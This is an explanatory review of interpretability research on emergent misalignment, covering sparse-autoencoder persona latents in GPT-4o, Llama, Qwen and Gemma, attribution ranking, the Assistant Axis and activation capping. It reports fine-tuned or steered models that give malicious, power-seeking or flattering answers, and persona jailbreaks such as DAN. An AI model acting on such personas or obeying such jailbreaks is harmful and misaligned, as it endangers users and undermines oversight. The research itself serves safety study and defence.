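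The loss experiment shows that raising #10 lowers the loss on wrong advice, but not that #10 rose for this reason. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how fine-tuning activates the latent. Many other changes would also lower the loss, including one that only affected answers in the training field. Why the model doesn't learn that narrow change is the central puzzle of emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared representations of the general and narrow solutions. They found that general misalignment reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text. This supports the loss-based explanation with a comparison that the GPT-4o study lacks.

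Steering shows that activating latent #10 is enough to cause broad misbehaviour. The claim that the fine-tuned models misbehave because of #10 is an inference from negative steering, which doesn't rule out other causes. Calling the cause a "persona" is also an inference, based on an interpretation of the latent's top examples and of jailbreaks. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, rather than strengthening one bad character. The search also missed latents that became less active, because it ranked only those that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later found some of these missed latents, which can re-align a misaligned model when researchers reactivate them.

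Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew what behaviour to look for, and they had prompts that elicited it and a grader that could recognise it without heavy sampling. Fine-tuning lasted only about 94 steps, with 6,000 examples in batches of 64, so the model's representations had little time to drift from those the SAE had learned. The dataset was narrow and the change in behaviour dramatic, so misalignment was likely to be among the most visible internal differences. After a developer's full post-training, with many kinds of data and no known fault, a standard SAE might no longer fit the model's representations. They suggest that researchers may then need crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for both models. All the SAE results also come from a single closed model, although *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*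 has since extended the search to models that outsiders can inspect.

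## Suppressed assistant features and latents found by attribution in GPT-4o

The search by Wang and colleagues left two gaps. It skipped latents whose activity fell, and it could miss a latent that drives malicious answers but whose activity changed little. OpenAI published a follow-up on each gap in December 2025.

### Latents that lose activity

In the first follow-up, Tom Dupré la Tour of OpenAI used the same SAE and model-diffing method to study the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. These latents have negative numbers, starting with #-1 for the largest drop. Dupré la Tour steered the misaligned models positively with each latent to test whether restoring its activity would re-align them. The steering strength was 0.4 times the median norm of the model's activations for every latent and at every token.

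Several latents re-aligned the models, and latent #-1 did so most completely. It brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, including the one trained on bad legal advice, where subtracting the toxic persona latent had not been enough. Incoherence also stayed below 1%, so #-1 probably doesn't lower the misalignment score by damaging the model. All the other re-aligning latents made the answers less coherent.

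Wang and colleagues, who first reported the result in an appendix in August 2025, point out a selection bias. They chose the latents whose activation fell for their ability to repair misaligned models, and those whose activation rose for their ability to corrupt GPT-4o. The best of 1,000 latents chosen for repair should repair models better than a latent chosen for something else, so the result does not show that losing #-1 matters more than gaining the toxic persona.

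Dupré la Tour calls #-1 the "assistant persona" latent, and the evidence for the name is fairly varied. In the chat format, each assistant reply opens with three tokens, and #-1 is the most active latent in the SAE on the third. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message. When the model answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, #-1 ranked ninth among the latents that were more active in the assistant's answers. On web pages, it is most active on instructional and consumer-advice text. GPT-5 compared answers steered in the positive and negative directions, and described the positive ones as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and the negative ones as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

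The SAE learned #-1 from the base model, so post-training probably reused an existing representation of how-to writing. The latent may represent the assistant as a character who cares about the user, or only the style of a consumer guide. Either could re-align a model on this test, since a plan to rob a bank would also be out of place in a consumer guide.

The other nine of the ten best re-aligning latents don't settle whether the group represents a helpful assistant. Four are active on various kinds of advice, and two on answers in question-and-answer text. The other three are active on quotes in official announcements, on legal and financial documents, and on sad news such as obituaries. The sad-news latent ranks second in the list but has no obvious connection to a helpful assistant. It may share a serious tone with the others, in contrast to the sarcasm in many of the latents whose activation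 rose.

Steering towards a good trait does not always work this well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test on Llama-3.3-70B, which gave 40.7% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Steering with an honesty direction taken from the aligned model raised its score on an honesty benchmark from 46.2% to between 74.6 and 79.4%, depending on the steering method, compared with 56.3% for the aligned model. However, 20.8 to 24.2% of the steered model's answers were still misaligned.

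Adding a fixed amount of #-1 also differs from restoring what fine-tuning removed. The added vector is large, at 0.4 times the length of a typical activation, and may raise the latent well above its level in the original GPT-4o. The experiment shows that extra #-1 is sufficient to re-align these models, but not whether the latent's decrease during fine-tuning helped make them misaligned.

### Protective latents and drivers

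Subtracting the falling latents from the original model is one way to test whether their loss is enough to cause misalignment. Dupré la Tour found that many of the best re-aligning latents caused little misalignment when subtracted. In contrast, adding the toxic and sarcastic latents misaligns the original model, and subtracting them re-aligns a misaligned one. Dupré la Tour therefore describes the toxic latents as "active drivers" of misalignment and the falling ones as "protective".

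The asymmetry makes sense if weakening the assistant representation doesn't determine what replaces it. Steering away from #-1 makes answers whimsical, not malicious. Malicious answers require a push toward malice, which the original model lacks. A misaligned model has that push, but a strong enough assistant representation can override it.

Toxic and protective activity probably don't just offset each other. If an answer turned malicious whenever toxic activity minus protective activity exceeded some threshold, subtracting enough of a protective latent would corrupt the original model just as adding a toxic one does. For many of these protective latents, that didn't happen, at least at the strength tested.

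Selection could also explain some of the asymmetry. Wang's group chose the toxic latents because they corrupt GPT-4o. Repair seems to be easier than corruption, because all ten of those latents could also repair a misaligned model. Latents chosen for their ability to repair should therefore do worse at corrupting, whatever their causal role. A fairer comparison would search the 1,000 falling latents for those that corrupt GPT-4o best when subtracted, then test how well they repair.

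The pattern also appears in open-weight models, which Vetter and colleagues re-aligned by restoring suppressed assistant and safety features. Dupré la Tour speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one. *Many Are My Names* (2026), an SAE study of Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, partly supports this. On average, a feature for the Assistant's traits or identity was active on 74.2% of tokens in default replies and 56.4% when the model played another role. These features were absent from characters in stories. Prompting a model to play a role therefore weakens the assistant's features but leaves much of their activity in place.

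### From activation change to attribution

The second gap arises because how much a latent changes is only weakly related to what it does. For example, if misaligned answers are shorter and contain fewer lists, latents for brevity will rise and latents for lists will fall, but neither change makes an answer malicious. A latent that strongly influences the answers, on the other hand, may rise too little to be shortlisted.

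The same problem occurs in steering more generally. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents in Gemma 2 models in two ways. The input score measures how well the text that activates a latent matches the tokens its direction promotes, and the output score measures how well those tokens match the latent's effect on generated text. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing latents only by their top statistical scores is suboptimal across several methods and tasks.

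The second OpenAI follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025), ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular answer. Attribution approximates the result of mean ablation, an experiment on a prompt and a misaligned answer that the model gave to it. The experiment sets the latent's component of the activation at one prompt token to its average over many prompts, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

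The calculation uses five quantities:

- a is the activation vector for that token, at a middle layer.
- ā is the average activation over a large range of prompts.
- d is the latent's decoder direction, taken here to have length 1.
- L is the cross-entropy loss on C.
- g is the gradient of L with respect to a, meaning the slope of L for a small change in each number in a.

Mean ablation changes the component along d from a · d to ā · d, so its effect on the loss is

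ΔL = L(component set to ā · d) − L(component left at a · d)

Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and the SAE has about two million. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids the extra runs by treating L as a straight line, so that the change in L is its slope times the size of the step. The slope along d is g · d. The step is ā · d − a · d, which equals −(a − ā) · d. Multiplying them gives

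ΔL ≈ δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give a and g, and each latent then costs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose g · d = −0.2, so each extra unit along d lowers the loss on C by 0.2, and (a − ā) · d = 3, so the component is 3 above its average. Then δ = −(−0.2)(3) = 0.6, which means that setting the latent to its average should raise the loss by 0.6. If L is the negative natural logarithm of the whole answer's probability, the answer would become about 55% as likely as before.

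A latent whose component is 10 above average but whose slope is only −0.01 has a δ of 0.1, even though it is much more active than the first. A latent with a slope of −0.5 whose component is exactly average has a δ of zero. Steering with that latent could make the answer more likely, but it contributed nothing to this answer. Dupré la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend computing attribution on answers that the model itself produced. Ranking by slope alone would find latents that could cause an answer, whether or not they did.

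Many latents make any fluent answer more likely, so the method compares two answers to the same prompt, a misaligned C and an aligned C′, and subtracts their attributions. The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, so the difference comes entirely from the gradients. If the latent in the worked example also has a slope of −0.2 for C′, the difference is zero. If its slope for C′ is +0.1, its attribution for C′ is −0.3 and the difference is 0.9. Dupré la Tour and Mossing average these differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs. The ranking needs only one model, but that model has to behave well on some samples and badly on others.

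The straight-line estimate is decent only if the slope stays roughly constant between a · d and ā · d. Where the loss is flat, the slope can be close to zero even though returning to the average would change the answer, so δ misses the latent. Integrated gradients can correct for this by averaging the slope along the path, but Dupré la Tour and Mossing used the straight-line estimate. They also ignored the SAE's encoder, so a latent's score can reflect the activity of other latents with overlapping directions. The scores come from the prompt, so they can't detect a latent that becomes active only once the model has started writing.

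### Comparing the two rankings

The first case study used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Dupré la Tour and Mossing sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between this model and a separate aligned one. They steered with the latents from both lists, subtracting them from the misaligned model and adding them to the aligned one. GPT-5 graded the answers.

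Compared with the list ranked by activation change, the attribution list contained more latents that could raise or lower the misalignment score, and the average change in score was larger. The tokens closest to its latents also made more sense than those in the original study. They include "outrage" for the first latent, "murdering" for the second, and "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral" for lower-ranked latents. Dupré la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by activation change to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many behaviours at once and more of the activation changes are irrelevant.

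Some of this success is expected from the method itself, because the formula for δ contains the slope g · d, and a latent with a steep slope should have a large effect under steering. The test is therefore good evidence that attribution finds latents able to change the behaviour, but weaker evidence that those latents produced the 35 misaligned answers. Running the actual mean ablation on each of the 100 remaining candidates would be feasible and would test this more directly.

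### The provocative latent

In the second case study, the model had a different fault. It sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Using 148 pairs of answers, Dupré la Tour and Mossing again found that the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the behaviour. They also found that the same latent came first in both case studies. Across both lists, it was the strongest latent for steering an aligned model towards either fault, with a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. (These are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model starts near zero.)

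In web text, the feature labeled "provocative" is most active on long political arguments about policy, government and ideology. The tokens closest to it include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "EVERYTHING". Steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary answers, often with violent rhetoric.

This result is some evidence against the view that such latents represent characters. A villain who wants to enslave humanity and a flatterer who tells users they are right don't seem like the same character, though both may exaggerate. A latent for extreme language might make both more likely without representing either. Latent #-1 may also represent a style, since steering towards it produces calm, practical prose. On this account, training on bad advice makes the model's style less measured, and some of what it writes in that style is malicious.

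The evidence for representing a character is stronger for the toxic persona latent, because it separates jailbreaks that describe a persona from jailbreaks that don't. The provocative latent seems to be a different latent, judging by its closest tokens. Some latents may therefore represent characters and others tones of voice, and steering can't easily distinguish them if strong steering with either kind produces malicious text. It might help to steer with the provocative latent on requests where strong language does no harm, such as a request for a football chant. If the model's language became more forceful but stayed friendly, that would suggest the latent represents a tone rather than a malicious character.

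The overlap between the two faults may also mean less than it seems to. A latent that strongly affects most open-ended answers could rank first for many kinds of misbehaviour, and two case studies are too few to rule that out.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence for an internal representation of the default assistant, using neither SAEs nor emergently misaligned models. The study mapped how Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent different characters. The researchers drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A grader model identified the answers in which the model took on the role, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over those answers to get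 the role's vector.

The group then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions along it. Characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from the nearer end, compared with 27 to 50% on the other nine leading directions.

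For interventions, they used a mean difference:

v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

This is the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Steering along the axis resembles steering with #-1. Lu's group tested it on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, which succeeded 65.3 to 88.5% of the time without steering. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, and the model usually still engaged with the question but replied harmlessly. Steering away made the models more willing to take on other identities. For example, when Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, poetic prose. Steering away made the jailbreaks succeed only slightly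 more often, but their success rates were already high, which left limited room for an increase.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role in the first turn of a conversation and then asked it a harmful question in the second, combining 2,750 openings with 440 questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant therefore indicates that the model may have adopted another character, but not which one. This fits a representation that protects against harmful behavior better than one that drives it.

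The axis also seems to exist in some form before chat training, as #-1 does. Lu's group took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steered the base models with it. The steered models completed "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and with religious callings less often. The character directions explain only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat replies, and much of the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

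Lu's group also designed an intervention called activation capping, which acts only when the component along the axis falls below a floor τ:

h′ = h − v̂ · min(h · v̂ − τ, 0)

If h · v̂ is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 along v̂ and brings the component up to 5. If h · v̂ is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The group set τ at about the assistant's average level and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. The group chose these settings by testing a range of them on persona jailbreaks from the same dataset, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new jailbreaks.

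Capping is more careful than adding a fixed amount of #-1 because it only returns the activation to a normal level. Using it on models trained on bad advice would show whether a normal amount of assistant activity is enough to re-align them. Lu and colleagues have tried it only on jailbreaks and on long conversations in which models drift away from the assistant without a jailbreak. The drift was small in conversations about coding and writing, and much larger when simulated users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own nature.

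## Persona features in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models

Only OpenAI can repeat the GPT-4o experiments, because the model's weights are closed. Two groups have looked for similar latents in open-weight models. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen worked on this in May 2025, stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work, and posted their early results that September as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues published a larger study of four models, in which they also searched web text for the origins of the latents.

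### Matching a shift to SAE directions

Arditi and Chen fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the dataset of bad medical advice from Turner's group. They ran the medical questions through each model before and after training and recorded activations at the last token before the assistant's reply, because they had found that this token carries a lot of information about the coming answer.

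For each layer, they averaged the activations over the questions and subtracted:

δ = (mean of h in the misaligned model) − (mean of h in the original model)

Arditi and Chen then computed the cosine similarity between δ and the decoder direction of each of the 131,072 latents in an SAE. For example, in two dimensions, a shift of (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and 0.45 with (0.8, −0.6). They kept the 200 latents with the highest similarity.

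Wang's group had instead measured how much each latent's activity rose over the whole prompt. The cosine method skips the encoder, so a latent can score well without ever becoming active, as long as its direction is roughly similar to that of the shift. The scores are also much lower than in the toy example. The ten latents that Arditi and Chen eventually selected in each model score from 0.079 to 0.134 in Llama and from 0.077 to 0.141 in Qwen. The best match among 131,072 random directions in spaces of this size would score about 0.07, so the weakest of the ten are only slightly above that chance level. If the ten Llama directions were perpendicular to one another, they would together account for only about 11% of the squared length of the shift.

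The ranking was therefore only a first filter. To see which latents affect behaviour, Arditi and Chen wrote 32 questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to return a lost wallet or keep the cash. They steered with each latent and measured how much the probability of the misaligned option changed. The effects were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen, so they studied layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. The test takes little compute but is crude, and they note that a latent favouring the letter A could do well on it.

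Arditi and Chen also searched 500,000 chats and 500,000 pre-training documents for the texts that activated each latent most strongly. Claude 4 Sonnet described each latent from these texts and rated its relevance to misalignment. They then picked ten latents per model by hand, using the descriptions, the ratings and the steering effects.

### Villains, manipulators and nonsense

The clearest "evil persona" in Llama is latent #87027, which is most active on versions of the DAN jailbreak that tell the assistant to be evil. When steered with this latent and offered one wish, Llama asked for a nuclear meltdown that would kill millions. Latent #16205 is most active on text about gaslighting and abusive relationships. When steered with it, Llama answered a question about ruling the world with a plan to control what people read, isolate the disobedient and make them feel at fault. The two latents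 make Llama malicious in different ways, and each way matches the text that activates the latent, which is decent evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

In Qwen, latent #89766 is most active on fictional villains such as Sauron, and #94077 on sarcasm. #129593 is most active on descriptions of cruelty and torture, and steering with it produces text about the pleasure of making people suffer.

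Several of the other latents are hard to describe as characters. Llama's #33274 is active on "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, but also on antonyms in general. Its #127533 is active just before a discriminatory quotation, such as on the opening quotation mark. The choice of token probably explains this, since a latent for "about to say something offensive" should be easiest to find at the last token before a reply. Qwen's ten latents include one for climate change denial and one for code injection attacks. Llama's #110281 responds to requests for nonsense. When steered with it, the model advised a user who wanted to make money quickly to fold a paper clip 17 times and open a temporal rift.

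Arditi and Chen trained their SAEs differently from OpenAI. They used the chat models and a mix of about 70% pre-training text, 30% chat data and 0.5% misaligned data, including bad medical advice. Training on bad advice might create latents that an SAE would not otherwise learn, so they trained three more SAEs for layer 11 of Llama to check. Training on chat data surfaced relevant latents well even without the misaligned examples, but training on pre-training text alone surfaced substantially fewer. They don't put much weight on this comparison. The difference could mean that chat training sharpened these representations, or just that jailbreaks are more common in chat logs than on web pages.

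### Ablating ten latents at once

Arditi and Chen next set all ten latents to zero in each misaligned model, at the one layer they had chosen, and sampled 64 answers to each of the eight standard questions. The misalignment rate fell substantially, but not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent.

This is a better test of what the misaligned models depend on than the negative steering in GPT-4o, which can overshoot. The result suggests that part of the misaligned behaviour depends on these ten latents. The rest could depend on other latents, other layers, or the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

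The experiment would be more convincing with a matched comparison, such as zeroing ten other latents that are about as active in the same layer. It also doesn't show how much each of the ten latents contributes. In Qwen, for example, the sarcasm latent might account for most of the effect and the villain latent for none.

### Good advice strengthens them too

Arditi and Chen also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, and many of the same latents grew stronger. The increase was smaller than after bad advice, but large enough to surprise them. There is no obvious reason why training on only correct medical advice would strengthen a gaslighting latent.

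They guessed, with "extremely low confidence", that chat training may suppress these latents so strongly that any further fine-tuning releases them a little. A commenter agreed and pointed to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, an earlier paper on how harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

Another commenter, who co-authored the original emergent-misalignment paper, suggested instead that narrow fine-tuning makes a model slightly worse in general, including at knowing how the assistant is supposed to behave. This fits the lower coherence of the model trained on good advice, and the very low but non-zero misalignment scores in the original paper after training on secure code.

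The two ideas could both be right, but they lead to somewhat different predictions. If fine-tuning releases suppressed latents, their activation should rise even when the model stays fully coherent, whereas if the cause is general damage, the rise should follow the loss of coherence. Neither group has tested these predictions.

A rise in one of these latents is not by itself a sign of misalignment. In the GPT-4o study, the rise in the toxic persona latent separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, which seems to conflict with this, but the two studies measured the rise differently. Wang's group averaged over whole prompts chosen to elicit misbehaviour, while Arditi and Chen looked at one token on medical questions. A rise after training on good advice is also compatible with perfect separation if training on bad advice always causes a larger one.

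The same co-author asked whether another fine-tuning run would yield the same latents, since the post used one run per model. The authors repeated the procedure with three random seeds. In Llama, all three runs shared 145 of their top 200 latents, including all ten hand-picked ones. In Qwen, they shared 158, but only five of the ten hand-picked latents appeared in all three runs, and nine appeared in at least two. Part of this instability comes from the cut-off at 200, since between 93 and 100% of one run's top 100 latents were in the top 200 of another. The ranking is therefore fairly stable when only the seed changes, but all the runs used the same medical data.

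### A benignly fine-tuned baseline

Vetter and colleagues dealt with the good-advice problem by changing the comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (all in their chat versions) on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. For every model and field, they also trained a second copy on good answers from the same field. They then ranked each latent i by

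Δᵢ = (mean activity in the bad-advice model) − (mean activity in the good-advice model)

Suppose that training on either good or bad legal advice raises a contracts latent by 0.8. Its Δ is zero, so it drops out. If a sarcasm latent rises by 0.5 after bad advice and by 0.3 after good advice, its Δ is 0.2. A comparison with the original model would have ranked the contracts latent above the sarcasm latent, even though the contracts latent has nothing to do with misalignment.

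The subtraction removes the 0.3 that both copies share, which might still matter. If malicious answers appear only once sarcasm passes some threshold, the shared part helps the model reach it. The method also cancels the effect of the training data's subject, but not every other difference between good and bad answers. For instance, bad answers might be more confident or less likely to tell the user to see a doctor.

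Misalignment rates ranged from 16.7 to 35.0% across the twelve bad-advice models, and no good-advice model exceeded 0.42%. Averaged over the three fields, 7 to 27% of latents shifted at all, depending on the model and layer, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases seemed irrelevant to alignment, responding to features such as prompt structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, Vetter's group found the same themes in all four models. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active. These patterns were clearest in the middle layers.

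### Steering with single latents

The group chose 25 to 39 latents per model by reading their descriptions, then steered the good-advice models with each one. About one in five latents induced misalignment. The table gives the best result for each model with incoherence capped at 10%.

| Model | Latents that induced misalignment | Strongest latent | Misalignment rate when steered | Highest rate after bad-advice training |
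| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona (#16410) | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Megalomaniacal declarations (#91914) | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise (#130649) | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist (#123426) | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column shows the highest value across the three fields. The paper's summary gives lower maxima, 22.9% for Llama and 24.6% for Qwen. By those figures, Llama's top latent would score slightly higher than fine-tuning.

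Latent #16410 in Gemma 3 is the closest match to GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. It activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil version of itself. When steered with it, Gemma 3 called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. The 62% result shows that this latent is more than enough to cause broad misalignment, but the group chose the steering strength for maximum effect, and fine-tuning may activate the latent much less.

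The evidence for a single persona is weakest in Qwen. Its best latent produced a misalignment rate of 16%, well below every rate that bad-advice training reached in that model. Perhaps Qwen's misalignment depends on several latents together, or the SAE splits the relevant representation across latents. The group may also have missed the best layer, since searching every layer would have taken too much compute.

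The successful latents also produce different kinds of malice. On the same prompt, Gemma 2's three strongest produced fantasies of worldwide worship, strict rules about gender, and calls to collective action. The second of these, #101487, must have affected at least three of the eight questions, not only the one about gender roles, because it reached 35% (84 of 240 answers) and each question contributes only 30 answers. The group notes that most of the successful latents involve the pursuit of power and control.

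Arditi and Chen had also picked three of the four successful Llama latents and one of the five in Qwen. Vetter's group used the same SAEs for these two models, so the overlap isn't fully independent, but the group's training data, baseline and ranking method were different. The agreement doesn't extend to how strong the latents are, and vivid samples are a poor guide to how often a latent makes the model misbehave. Llama's "evil persona" latent, which gave dramatic examples in the earlier study, produced only 7.1% misaligned answers here, while the manipulation latent produced 20.8%.

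### The random-latent control

The control with 50 random latents gave similar results in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2. The random latents' average best misalignment rate was 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 2.22% and 3.28% for the latents chosen by meaning. Across all three models, the chosen latents' average best rate was 3.27 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 4.70), and they were 12.5 percentage points more likely to reach a misalignment rate of 10%.

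Using many random latents strengthens this control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from social events, and a single random direction shifted the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. One random direction can therefore overstate or understate the general effect of steering, and a sample of 50 gives a much better estimate.

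The control has two gaps. First, Vetter and colleagues report it for three models but not for Gemma 3, the source of the 62% result. The omission probably doesn't matter much for a number so large, but nobody knows how easily arbitrary steering makes Gemma 3 malicious. Second, a random draw from the top 200 latents mostly picks ones for formatting and prompt structure. Latents for harmless but theatrical writing would be a harder test of whether malicious content is what matters.

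On average, four in five of the latents that looked relevant to a human reader induced no misalignment, so a latent's description predicts little about its effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that SAE geometry, particularly how close other decoder directions are to the latent's own, partly predicts how much steering a latent needs for a fixed effect. The correlation reached 0.55 in absolute value in Gemma 2 models and 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some latents may therefore represent something relevant to misalignment but fail to induce it because of where their decoder directions lie relative to others.

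### Shift, induction and suppression come apart

Vetter and colleagues measured how much each latent's activity rises with fine-tuning, how well adding it to an aligned model induces misalignment, and how well subtracting it from a misaligned model removes the misalignment. The three measures rank the latents differently. If fine-tuning caused misalignment mainly by activating one persona latent, that latent should score high on all three. The table lists some of their latents, with figures for the fields in the order medicine, law, security. A shift rank of 1 is the largest increase in activity.

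| Latent | Shift rank | Misalignment when added | Misalignment when subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, no steering | | | 35.0%, 25.4%, 27.1% |
| #16410, harmful jailbreak persona | 120, 87, 92 | 62.1% | 5.4%, 16.3%, 6.3% |
| #6370, AI colonization briefing | 21, 142, 87 | 4.4% | 4.2%, 8.8%, 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, no steering | | | 27.5%, 16.7%, 18.8% |
| #91914, megalomaniacal declarations | 74, 174, 330 | 35.9% | 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.8% |
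| #101487, prescriptive gender morality | 130, 32, 166 | 35.0% | 11.7%, 14.6%, 9.6% |
| #36621, sarcastic praise | 4, 4, 5 | 10.4% | 13.8%, 6.7%, 9.6% |
| Qwen, no steering | | | 25.4%, 21.3%, 26.7% |
| #123426, Machiavellian strategist | 645, 107, 1,430 | 16.3% | 4.2%, 17.9%, 14.6% |
| #94077, exaggerated sarcastic praise | 241, 5, 48 | 10.4% | 4.2%, 5.0%, 11.7% |

Gemma 2's sarcasm latent is near the top of the shift ranking in every field but induces far less misalignment than #91914, which rose much less. Qwen's most powerful latent is outside the top 600 in two of the three fields. These examples fit the overall lack of correlation between shift and steering effect. Since the group steered only with latents that had risen a lot in at least one field, the result shows only that rank within this shortlist is a poor predictor of steering effect. Shift size may still help narrow down the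 131,072 latents.

How strongly a latent induces misalignment does not reliably predict how well subtracting it suppresses misalignment. Gemma 3's #6370, which is active on science fiction about AI and dystopias, barely induces misalignment, yet subtracting it works better in medicine and law than subtracting #16410. In Gemma 2, #91914 and #101487 are about equally good at inducing misalignment, but subtracting only #91914 removes nearly all of it. The group suggests that subtraction works best when the way a latent makes a model misbehave matches what drives the fine-tuned model's misbehavior. On that view, Gemma 2's misalignment has more to do with megalomania (#91914) than with gender morality (#101487).

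This is plausible, but the subtraction results could have another explanation. Several of the eight questions invite talk of power or the future of humanity, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Steering away from dystopian themes could make it hard to write a malicious answer to those questions, regardless of what made the model malicious. Arditi and Chen's ablation avoids this problem better, but it treats ten latents as a group. Zeroing #6370 and #91914 individually would combine the two approaches and be an informative next step.

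Adding latents that fine-tuning had suppressed worked about as well as subtracting harmful ones, as OpenAI had found in GPT-4o. Adding a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced Llama's misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. One for polite uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%, and one for safety and consent warnings left Qwen's at 2.5%. In most cases, the effect carried over to the other fields. Polite uncertainty is more a way of speaking than a character, so the Gemma 2 result gives some support to the idea that style matters as much as persona.

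Security was the hardest field to repair. Neither kind of steering made the misaligned models more coherent, which the group reads as a sign that steering targets misalignment and not general answer quality. They didn't test whether the repaired models had lost other abilities.

### Tracing the latents to web text

The SAE latents exist before the harmful fine-tuning, so Vetter and colleagues asked where they came from. The four models' pre-training data isn't public, so they used one million web pages, split equally among 24 topics, from the open pre-training corpus Dolma 3. They ran each page through the models and, for each of 23 latents that had induced misalignment, ranked the pages by the latent's average activity.

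The top pages for many latents involve dark fictional characters, domination and coercive control. They include descriptions of villains on fan sites, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who present harm as self-defence. Latent #16410 in Gemma 3 has the clearest villain profile. The top pages for the sarcasm latents cover many topics and genres and have only irony and mockery in common. For some of these latents, no topic accounts for more than a tenth of the top pages. Many of the pages are blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral questions, so much of the relevant text is not directly harmful.

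To check that the ranking had found something real, the group fine-tuned each model on a latent's top 1,000 pages. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases and entered the top 200 in eight cases. This is reassuring but not very surprising, since training on text that activates a latent should usually strengthen it.

### Human-written pages and synthetic answers

The group also tested whether these pages cause emergent misalignment. They took the top 50,000 pages for each of three latents, one each from Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama. They filtered the pages with a language model that scored quality and harmful content, used another prompt to generate a question that each page could answer, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. They then made two main versions of the data. In one, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the original wording and tone as far as possible. In the other, it used the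 page only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

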